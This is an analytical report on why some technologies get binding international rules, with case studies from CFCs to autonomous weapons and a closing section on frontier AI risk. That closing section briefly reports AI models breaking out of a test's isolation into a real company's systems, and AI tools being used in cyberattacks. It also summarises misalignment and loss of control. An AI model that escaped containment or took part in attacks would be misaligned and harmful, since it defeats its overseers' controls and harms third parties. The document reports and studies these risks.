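Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and too many factories made them. Substitutes would be specialty chemicals that only companies with large research budgets could make, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. The CFCs in a refrigerator were a small part of its price, so most customers could afford the increase, but they would not pay it without a binding limit.

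Smith puts the early 1980s operating income of the CFC business at 3 per cent of sales after tax, which on sales of $600 million would be $18 million a year. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, or about 28 years of that income, so the investment made sense only if the new products earned much more. DuPont hoped that HCFCs would meet up to 40 per cent of the future demand for CFCs. Even at five times the old price, that volume would bring in twice the old revenue (0.4 × 5 = 2), although the new chemicals also cost more to make.

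In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager explained how a producer can profit from restrictions on its own product: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." When regulators restrict an old product, its price rises, and the company can then sell the new one. But DuPont chose not to raise its CFC prices sharply in 1987 because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes.

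Some people say that substitutes were ready before the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought instead that the treaty had pushed companies in directions they had considered impossible two years earlier.

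Dugoua (2021) tested these claims in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes. She compared them with patents and articles that mentioned industrial pollutants with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the numbers were steady. Afterwards, patents grew by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

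Patents increased gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they should have rushed to patent as soon as the treaty was signed. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment around them. The peer-reviewed version, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), also concludes that the treaty increased innovation.

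Her results are strong evidence against the claim of a secret breakthrough. They show less clearly how much of the increase was due to the treaty, because the NASA panel's report and DuPont's own decision to abandon CFCs came only six months after it. A weaker version of the profit explanation remains possible, in which DuPont expected to develop substitutes but did not have them ready. In 1986 and 1987 its research on substitutes took less than half the share of sales that the company usually devoted to research, and it made a large effort only after the treaty was signed.

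Fear of a unilateral American ban explains DuPont's behavior in 1986 better than profit does. DuPont could also have expected higher prices from substitutes in 1981, when the new Reagan administration opposed regulation, but it had stopped working on them. By 1986, Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict American controls were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had already lost a market that its European rivals kept, and an international treaty would bind them too. The threat of American regulation also explains why the Europeans moved later, since it would have hurt their largest competitor.

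There is less evidence that liability or reputation led producers to accept limits. Maxwell and Briscoe's account, written with help from DuPont officials, gives no role to fear of lawsuits. A patient with skin cancer would have found it very difficult to show that one company's CFCs had caused it. Reputation did affect how DuPont made its 1988 announcement. A vice-president argued that other producers would soon withdraw and that DuPont should go first and get most of the credit. But concern for its image had not stopped the company from refusing the senators' request a few weeks earlier.

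New science best explains the date of the 1988 decision, which DuPont made within days of the NASA panel's report. Heckert later said the company had not hesitated once it had hard evidence. Yet other companies read the same report and did not act. Falkner notes that the report was not conclusive and called for no particular policy, so DuPont could have defended the 50 per cent cut as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs did. By then DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years. The report gave it a reason to move faster, and stricter rules were likely to follow anyway.

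These motives worked together. A company with no prospect of selling substitutes would probably have fought a threatened American ban, as DuPont did in 1980. Falkner also warns against treating the treaty as an industry plan. The producers had fought regulation for more than ten years, and the treaty was a second-best result for them.

### What the users did

Some of DuPont's customers did not buy the substitutes it hoped to sell them. European aerosol manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. Electronics companies had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont was looking for a similar solvent. But cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of a computer, and companies such as AT&T found other cleaning methods or stopped cleaning the boards. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 per cent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to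 126,500 in 1992.

Refrigeration companies worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to find a solution. DuPont had once resisted a phase-out of CFCs, but later planned to stop making them in 1994. American car manufacturers objected that 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and the government asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

DuPont's expected profits also shrank because Congress taxed the windfall from restricted CFCs and, in 1990, provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. A producer that supports a limit because it expects to gain may therefore gain less than it expected.

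### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil before planting to kill insects, weeds and diseases. Around 2000, Albemarle and Great Lakes Chemical in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel made about 75 per cent of the world's supply. The industry was therefore at least roughly as concentrated as CFC production, but none of the three companies had a replacement that growers would accept for all their crops.

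Methyl bromide releases bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. Scientists were less certain how much a ban would help, because the oceans and burning vegetation also release the gas. CorpWatch, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, reports in its profile *Methyl Bromide Working Group* that the producers' American lobby disputed the evidence of harm, denied that alternatives existed and formed alliances with growers.

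In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol still added methyl bromide to the treaty's binding controls and agreed to freeze it at its 1991 level. In 1997 they agreed that richer countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The United States had planned to ban it in 2001, but Congress postponed the ban to match the treaty after American strawberry growers complained that their Mexican competitors could use the gas for many more years.

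The phase-out had large exceptions. It did not cover gas used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping. A country could also ask the other parties to exempt a "critical use", and EPA's *Methyl Bromide* says growers had to show they had no technically and economically feasible alternative. In 2005, the first year of the ban, the exemptions allowed the United States more than a third of what it had used in 1991. EPA (2015) was still authorizing critical uses for 2016, but only for Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork, and the amount was about 1 per cent of the 1991 level.

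The outcome depended mainly on the users. An electronics company could change its cleaning method at little cost, but a strawberry grower who lost a crop to disease could lose most of a year's income. Growers were also numerous and influential in California and Florida, which together used about 80 per cent of the methyl bromide that American farmers put on their fields, so the producers needed to do little more than support them.

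### Hydrofluorocarbons

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. Scientists had established this well before governments restricted HFCs, so the 2016 agreement was not precautionary in the sense used here.

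By the 2010s HFCs were in a similar commercial position to CFCs in 1986. The basic chemicals were cheap, and Chinese companies made much of the world's supply. The American companies Honeywell and DuPont held important patents on the successors to HFCs, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down in the air within days or weeks. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that DuPont supported a phase-out of HFCs. The lobby DuPont had helped to found in 1980, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, also supported it.

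Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2009, but the parties did not agree to do so until October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. Their amendment requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Richer countries began their cuts in 2019, while India, Pakistan and a few other hot countries have until 2032 to begin, according to *Lessons from Ozone*, a Third Bit blog post on the treaty's history. India had long resisted the amendment, partly because it feared that its manufacturers would have to pay for patented replacements. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment.

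Producers could support a limit and still oppose the least harmful alternative. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs. In May 2017 its chief executive met the head of the EPA to discuss them. The Intercept (2018) reports that lobbying records show the company also wanted the agency's help in holding back more environmentally friendly coolants. Chemours needed a rule strict enough to displace HFCs but not HFOs, much as DuPont had wanted to limit CFCs and protect HCFCs.

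### 3M's withdrawal from PFOS

Perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) repels water, oil and stains. Manufacturers used it and related chemicals in firefighting foam, metal plating and fabric treatments such as Scotchgard. The American company 3M made most of the world's supply, a larger share than DuPont ever had of CFCs.

In the late 1990s 3M found PFOS in blood-bank samples from people who had never worked with it. The chemical does not break down in nature and accumulates in the body, and high doses killed laboratory monkeys. Nobody had established that the small amounts in ordinary people's blood harmed them. 3M reported its findings to the EPA, which was preparing to act. In May 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS, and it had largely done so by the end of 2002. As with CFCs at DuPont, the products affected made up about 2 per cent of the company's sales.

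3M could sell a new version of Scotchgard, based on a related chemical with a shorter carbon chain, without governments first banning the old version, and it neither waited for a treaty nor called for one. A dominant producer with an established brand can change what its customers buy by withdrawing a product, at least until a competitor starts selling the original. DuPont was in a weaker position because it had only about a quarter of the CFC market and its customers could easily have bought from its rivals.

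Competitors did take over some of the PFOS market. Production in China grew from less than 50 tonnes a year to more than 200 by 2006, still far below the several thousand tonnes 3M had made. Sweden proposed in 2005 that the Stockholm Convention cover PFOS, and in May 2009, nine years after 3M's announcement, the parties agreed to restrict it rather than eliminate it. They allowed its continued use in metal plating, semiconductors and some other products for which manufacturers said they had no adequate substitute.

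The listing of PFOS was at least partly precautionary. The parties knew that the chemical spread around the world, persisted and poisoned animals, but they had much weaker evidence that it harmed people. Even in 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it only as possibly carcinogenic. The restriction was easier to accept because the company with the most to lose had already left the market.

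### The lead additive in petrol

In the 1920s American companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. By the mid-1990s the British company Octel, later renamed Innospec, was nearly the only producer left. Its main American competitor stopped making the additive in 1994 and bought it from Octel instead.

Refineries had good substitutes for lead. They could produce petrol that did not need it, or add ethanol and other compounds instead, at a modest extra cost. The harm from lead was also better established than the harm in any of the other cases. By the 1980s researchers had shown that lead impaired children's mental development and that the amount in people's blood fell when countries used less leaded petrol.

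But a ban would cost Octel, the last producer, its market for the additive without giving it a comparable one, because the new business would go to refineries and makers of other additives. Octel kept selling to countries that had not banned the additive and used the income to buy other businesses. In 2010 the company, by then renamed Innospec, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing foreign officials. In Iraq it had paid officials to make sure that a competing additive failed a field test.

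Governments never adopted a global treaty against leaded petrol. The United States banned it for cars in 1996, and most European countries agreed to eliminate it under a regional treaty in 1998. Elsewhere, a voluntary partnership that UNEP helped start in 2002 persuaded governments one at a time to phase it out, and helped them do so. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

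The lack of a treaty has another possible explanation besides the producer's resistance. Lead from exhaust pipes falls mostly near the road, so each country got most of the benefit of its own ban and could act alone. This fits Dimitrov's finding that governments make environmental treaties mainly when they know that harm crosses borders. Governments that had not banned lead were usually short of money for their refineries or under pressure from their fuel industries, rather than waiting for their neighbors to go first.

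### Comparing the five cases

| Chemical | Main producers | Substitutes when governments acted | Who stood to gain from a limit | Scientific evidence then | Rule and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large companies, with DuPont at 27% of the world market | Known, but needing development for many uses | The large producers | Mechanism established, damage disputed | Binding cut of 50%, 1987; phase-out, 1990 |
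| Methyl bromide | Three companies with about 75% | Inadequate for some crops | Makers of other pesticides | Destroys ozone, but human share uncertain | Binding freeze, 1992; phase-out by 2005 with exemptions, 1997 |
| HFCs | Several Western companies and many Chinese ones | On sale, many under patent | Owners of the patents | Warming established | Binding cut of up to 85%, 2016 |
| PFOS | 3M with most of the market until 2000, then smaller companies | Good for fabrics, inadequate for some industrial uses | Makers of other stain repellents, including 3M | Persistence and harm to animals established, harm to people disputed | Binding restriction with exemptions, 2009 |
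| Lead additive | Octel, almost alone from the mid-1990s | Good and affordable | Refineries and makers of other additives | Harm to children established | No global treaty; regional treaty, 1998; last national ban, 2021 |

Neither the number of producers nor the strength of the evidence predicts whether binding limits follow. A global treaty limits HFCs, which had many producers, but none was made for lead additive, whose industry was the most concentrated. Governments also limited CFCs on weaker evidence than they had against lead.

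Producers' support for a treaty best tracks whether the leading ones expected to sell the replacement and needed a rule to create a market for it. Both were true for CFCs and HFCs, and large producers supported binding limits on them. 3M had a replacement for PFOS but could introduce it without a treaty. The makers of methyl bromide and lead additive had no comparable replacement to sell, and they resisted limits.

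Producers' support was not necessary for a binding rule, however. Governments limited methyl bromide over its producers' objections, and it probably helped that they could add it to the Montreal Protocol, which already had scientific panels, trade rules and a fund for poorer countries. HFCs and PFOS also came under existing treaties. Of the four global limits in the table, only the one on CFCs required governments to negotiate a new set of controls, and it most needed the largest producer's cooperation.

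The quality of substitutes matters most for how complete a limit is. Methyl bromide and PFOS had important uses for which customers said they had no good alternative, and the rules on both chemicals included exemptions for those uses. For most uses of CFCs, companies found replacements faster than the treaty required.

Five cases are too few to prove any of this. If a factor unrelated to producers' support were present in two of the five cases, it would have a one in ten chance of matching exactly the two in which producers supported a treaty, because there are ten ways to choose two cases from five. Testing four unrelated factors of this kind would give about a 34 per cent chance of at least one perfect match (1 − 0.9⁴). The cases are also not independent, because HFCs were on the market as a result of government restrictions on CFCs, and DuPont was a leading producer of both.

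These cases are also famous because they ended in a treaty or a scandal. Where a few producers quietly persuaded governments not to propose a limit, there may be no negotiation to study. Including such cases could make producer concentration look like a greater obstacle to binding limits than it does here.

The effects of concentration and substitutes are also hard to separate. In a forum discussion that Dlal started in 2024, one participant called ozone an exceptionally easy problem because the industry was heavily concentrated, had few factories and could easily change its technology. These advantages may have had a common cause, since only large companies could afford the research and testing that substitutes required. And if Dugoua is right, the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. An official in 1986 who used the products then on sale to judge whether CFCs could be replaced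 would have been too pessimistic.

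## Why do some technologies get binding rules early and others only guidance?

Governments usually issue guidance while a technology is new and make it binding once industries have grown up around the technology. But in 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. States have discussed autonomous weapons in the same forum since 2014 without agreeing on a single binding rule.

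### Collingridge's dilemma between states

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but knows too little about its harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz). For example, many of the world's refineries and cars already depended on leaded petrol by the time researchers had measured its harm to children.

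Rabitz argues that agreement between states has a similar timing problem. One government can act on its own judgment of an unclear risk, but a treaty needs many governments to reach compatible judgments. They may disagree about whether a new technology does harm, whether it can work and whether it will make money. The few states that have the technology also want different rules from the rest. Both obstacles shrink as researchers learn more and the technology spreads to more countries, so binding rules become easier to agree.

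By then lock-in has set in. Companies have built plants, universities train specialists, and public agencies exist to promote the technology. Early guidance adds to the lock-in, because negotiators build on existing rules instead of starting again. Rabitz therefore expects rules to become more binding without changing much in substance. For example, if guidelines ask reactor operators to report accidents within a day, a treaty might make that reporting mandatory, but lock-in makes it unlikely that the treaty would also require operators to close their oldest reactors.

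In the made-up example below, the chance of agreeing a strict treaty rises as a technology ages, but the share of future harm that the treaty could prevent falls. Multiplying the two gives the share of future harm that governments can expect to prevent by negotiating at a given age. How bad the dilemma is depends on how fast each one changes.

| Age of the technology | Chance of a strict treaty | Preventable harm, fast lock-in | Expected reduction | Preventable harm, slow lock-in | Expected reduction |
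|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| 15 years | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| 25 years | 70% | 20% | 14% | 70% | 49% |
| 35 years | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 60% | 54% |

If lock-in is fast, governments do best to negotiate a treaty at 15 years, and even then they prevent only a fifth of the harm. If it is slow, a treaty negotiated at 35 years still prevents more than half of the harm to come, although the damage done before then counts against waiting. Rabitz's pessimism holds only where lock-in grows faster than agreement becomes easier, and he does not estimate either speed.

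### Synthetic biology and nuclear safety

Synthetic biology is Rabitz's example of a technology at the early stage. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the military uses of synthetic biology without agreeing on specific rules, and that treaty still has no system for verifying compliance. Governments have adopted several non-binding decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol, but they cannot agree on where synthetic biology ends and ordinary genetic engineering begins. Robert Falkner and Nico Jaspers similarly found that uncertainty hindered global rules on nanotechnology.

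The synthetic biology case is weaker evidence than it looks. The non-binding decisions mostly restate duties governments already have, and the Cartagena Protocol's import procedure applies to many of the organisms that synthetic biologists make. Some of the new rules may be weak because an older binding treaty already covers part of the subject. Governments may also see no urgent harm to prevent, in which case they would issue only guidance even if they were certain about the science and had equal capacities.

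Nuclear power is Rabitz's example of a mature technology. A few countries built the first reactors in the 1950s. By 2024, 32 countries had reactors, although half of the reactors were in China, France and the United States. Most early international safety rules, such as the standards the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued in 1978, were voluntary.

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within a year governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and the other on helping the country where it happens. Both largely turned existing voluntary practice into law, and neither does anything to prevent an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and made some existing technical standards binding. Its rules on reporting and review are weak, and monitoring is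 still disputed.

Article 6 of that convention shows the effect of lock-in. A government that finds a reactor unsafe and cannot upgrade it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider the country's energy supply, the alternatives and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. A country that gets half its electricity from such reactors can therefore keep them running for years without breaking the treaty.

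The binding conventions on liability for nuclear accidents fit Rabitz's account less well. Governments signed them in 1960 and 1963, when few states had reactors and little was known about the risks. The conventions settled who would pay after an accident and let governments cap the amount. The cap suited reactor operators, and their suppliers were protected because victims could claim only from the operator. As with the chemical companies that expected to sell substitutes, producers wanted binding rules, and the rules came early.

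Lock-in is also hard to recognize. If a treaty repeats earlier guidance, lock-in may have stopped governments from asking for more, or they may never have wanted more and agreed on the content first and its legal form later. Rabitz's argument depends on what states would have done without lock-in, which nobody can observe. His case is stronger because even the shock of Chernobyl did not produce strict international inspection, and because the legal scholar Menno Kamminga traced the gaps in the rules to the nuclear industry's preferences.

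### The Cartagena Protocol

Negotiators drafted the Cartagena Protocol under the conditions that Rabitz considers least favorable. Farmers had grown genetically modified crops on a large scale only since 1996, and the effects on wild plants and insects were uncertain. In 1999 the United States, Argentina and Canada had about 99 per cent of the land planted with these crops worldwide. Together with Australia, Chile and Uruguay, they formed the Miami Group, which wanted as few restrictions on exports as possible.

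The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, mainly because the Miami Group objected to covering bulk grain. Governments agreed on a binding text in Montreal the following January. It entered into force in 2003 and now has more than 170 parties.

Negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety reached agreement partly by setting different rules for two parts of the trade in genetically modified organisms. Exporters must give notice and wait for consent only for organisms that will be released into the environment, which are mostly seed. This duty does not apply to maize and soybeans for food, animal feed and processing, which make up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop for domestic use must post information about it in a shared database within 15 days. Importing countries may then decide under their own laws whether to let it in, and the shipping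 documents must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The protocol does not cover most medicines for people.

*Technology and International Institutions* (Rabitz, 2023) compares international rules by scope (how much of a technology they cover) and depth (how precise, binding and well supported they are). The protocol is fairly deep for seed but shallow for grain, so the exporters got the weakest rules for the goods they sold most.

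Most of the main exporters did not join the Cartagena Protocol. The United States could not join because it has never ratified the parent convention on biodiversity. Argentina and Canada signed but did not ratify, and Australia did not sign. Their absence did less damage than it would do to a treaty that limits production, because the importing states that wanted the rule could apply it themselves. A country that imports seed can stop a shipment at its own border whether or not the exporter has joined. Importing states needed the treaty mainly to agree on a common procedure and to defend their decisions in trade disputes.

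### Marine geoengineering

The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty against dumping waste at sea, lets its parties dump only the materials on a short list, which they can agree to extend. In 2007 they had to decide how to treat ocean fertilization, in which a ship spreads iron to make plankton grow. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks with them when they die. Several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this. Scientists doubted that much carbon would stay down and warned that the decaying plankton could use up oxygen in deeper water.

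In 2008 the parties adopted a non-binding resolution that ocean fertilization should go ahead only for legitimate scientific research. A company still spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada in 2012. In October 2013 the parties adopted an amendment that would make the restriction binding and require a permit for the research. The amendment applies only to listed techniques. Ocean fertilization is the only one listed so far, but the parties can add others.

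The amendment is not in force, as far as its record to 2025 shows. At least 34 of the more than 50 parties, or two-thirds, must formally accept it, and fewer than ten had done so twelve years after its adoption. It therefore does not meet the test for a precautionary regime, although governments wrote it before scientists had established the harm.

The history of the ocean fertilization amendment also weakens the argument that lock-in shaped the nuclear treaties. As with those treaties, governments repeated earlier guidance in a treaty text with little change, but they did so because they had already settled the content in 2008. There was almost no industry, and nothing locked them in. The lack of an industry may explain the slow ratification. Hardly anyone was fertilizing the ocean, so no company was lobbying against the amendment and no government was in a hurry to accept it.

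### Blinding lasers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. In October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, they added a protocol on blinding lasers. It took effect in 1998, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it.

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A few had begun to develop portable lasers that could also destroy eyesight, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden had been asking for a ban since the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists and military experts to study the weapons' effects. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon changed its policy and soon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser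 it had been about to buy.

The ban only stops states from using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people's unaided eyes. States may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily, aim weapons or damage optical equipment, even if someone goes blind by accident. Armies therefore gave up one kind of weapon and kept the lasers they relied on.

Collingridge's dilemma hardly arose with blinding laser weapons, because doctors already knew, without evidence from a war, what a strong laser does to the retina. Governments banned the weapons before they had spread but after scientists had established the harm, so the ban was early but not precautionary in the sense used here.

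China's offer to sell blinding lasers and the cancelled American order suggest that there was at least some demand for them, so the ban may have prevented some purchases. But if the lasers were of little use in war, states may have given up a weapon they would never have bought.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the soldier who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that the subject reached the United Nations through a human rights report in 2013. It moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because the main worry was that such weapons would break the laws of war, and talks began in Geneva in 2014.

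Support for a treaty grew, but its opponents hardly changed their position. At the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations, according to *Killer Robots* (2021), a statement by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks the next year. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3. More than 120 countries favored negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

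The official texts became slightly more definite. In 2023, according to a document from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down.

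The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". It also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

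The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the result and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier in a General Assembly committee.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol that all the others want. This explains why growing support for binding rules on autonomous weapons made so little difference. It doesn't explain why states banned blinding lasers but not autonomous weapons, because the same rule applied to both.

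Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in at least three ways. Autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, from drones to air defences, so a broad ban would affect much more of an army's equipment than the laser ban did. Autonomy is also hard to verify. According to Anews, public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, and a drone that a pilot controls may look the same as one that chooses its own targets. Finally, states are already investing in autonomous weapons and reports of their use in battle are increasing, whereas few armies had made comparable plans for blinding lasers by 1995.

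Campaigners have tried to narrow the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban only those that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. The conference's president expects the next two years of talks to separate the weapons that governments can prohibit from those they can only regulate. A protocol on the weapons they can prohibit would be more like the laser ban, although the leading military powers would still give up more than they did under that ban.

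The campaigners also use Collingridge's argument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". In 2021 Human Rights Watch opposed purely voluntary measures, such as an American proposal for a code of conduct, arguing that they would make widespread use easier. Rabitz likewise thinks that weak early rules make strong ones harder to adopt later. The evidence from other technologies is mixed, since voluntary rules on ocean fertilization and nuclear accidents did become treaty texts.

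### What the early agreements have in common

Four conditions might explain why some technologies get binding rules early: the rule covers something narrow, little money or military advantage is at stake yet, the harm is familiar, and governments can attach the rule to an existing treaty.

| Technology | Object | Value at stake | Harm | Existing treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | One type of weapon | Low | Well understood | Yes | Binding ban in force, with the major powers |
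| Ocean fertilization | One technique | Low | Uncertain | Yes | Binding text, not in force |
| Modified crops | Many organisms, with strict duties mainly for seed | High | Uncertain | Yes | Binding procedure in force, without most large exporters |
| Synthetic biology | Broad and hard to define | Low so far | Uncertain | Yes | Guidance |
| Autonomous weapons | Broad | High | Familiar in kind, hard to predict | Yes | Talks, legal form undecided |

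The narrowness of what is being regulated explains the differences among the five technologies better than an existing treaty or low commercial value. Governments wrote binding texts for both narrow technologies, and they reached agreement on modified crops by confining the strict duties mainly to seed. All five technologies had an existing treaty, so that condition cannot explain why their outcomes differ, though it may still save time, as it did when governments added chemicals to the Montreal Protocol. Low commercial value does not explain the outcomes either, because synthetic biology has earned little so far and has only guidance.

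Blinding lasers are the only technology in the table that met all four conditions, and the only one whose main producers accepted a binding ban that took effect. We cannot tell from one case which conditions mattered. An army that expects little from a weapon will probably agree to a ban whether it is narrow or broad, and the laser ban may have been narrow only because armies wanted to keep their other lasers.

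Modified crops are the hardest case for this explanation, because they were already valuable and the harm was uncertain. A treaty was still possible because importing countries could apply the rules themselves. Governments have no similar option for autonomous weapons, because refusing to buy them does not stop an enemy from using them at the border.

CFCs are an even larger exception, both to the four conditions and to Rabitz's theory. By 1987 they were nearly sixty years old and in use around the world, so he would expect a treaty to confirm existing practice. Governments instead agreed to deep cuts, partly because the largest producers hoped to sell substitutes. Rabitz allows for such variation and suggests it may come from the kind of technology or the design of the treaty.

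Mature weapons can also get strict rules if the states that want those rules negotiate without the others. Human Rights Watch recommends this route for autonomous weapons and cites the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Armies had laid landmines for decades before the 1997 ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, gave notice that they would leave because they might need the mines again.

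## How certain is the evidence of harm from frontier AI?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has already helped criminals carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, models that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into a real company's systems. The evidence that frontier models could cause a catastrophe is much weaker, and nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause one.

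*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, which can end in a loss of control. The paper treats accidents as making the other risks worse, but accidents also do harm by themselves. Another category is slow social changes such as mass unemployment, and a limit on a dangerous product would do little about them.

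For each danger, it helps to ask separately whether AI causes the harm, how large the harm could be, and at what level of capability it begins.

### Cyberattacks

Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, for example, a group that allegedly worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the survey's chair). Much of this evidence comes from the AI companies' own security analyses. It shows that attackers use AI, but not how many of their attacks would have failed without it.

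Tests show more clearly what the models can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations, cites CyberGym, a test in which AI agents must reproduce known security flaws in real software. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The best models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1 per cent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 22.6 per cent a year earlier. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser, who had begun to use such models, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 or 30 a month in 2025.

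The Firefox figure records a benefit, since attackers can no longer use a bug once it is fixed. Reproducing a known flaw is also easier than breaking into a well-defended network. The models can clearly do much of the work of both attack and defence, and it is uncertain which side will gain more.

The possible scale of the harm is also uncertain. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people could eventually recover. One of their examples is an attack that cripples a country's banks or infrastructure. The AI-assisted attacks described so far are much smaller.

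The danger of cyberattacks probably rises gradually as models improve, because each model that finds a few more flaws makes attacks a little easier. If so, each state's restraint would reduce the harm somewhat, and states would face an ordinary prisoners' dilemma, with no threshold to help them coordinate.

### Biological weapons

The main fear about biology is that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A survey by Bengio and colleagues reports that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those results do not show that the models would give such help. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the same survey found substantial uncertainty about the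 real-world risk, because biological weapons are hard to make.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. The trial found no benefit from AI on its primary measure, completion of the main sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, as did five of the 76 without.

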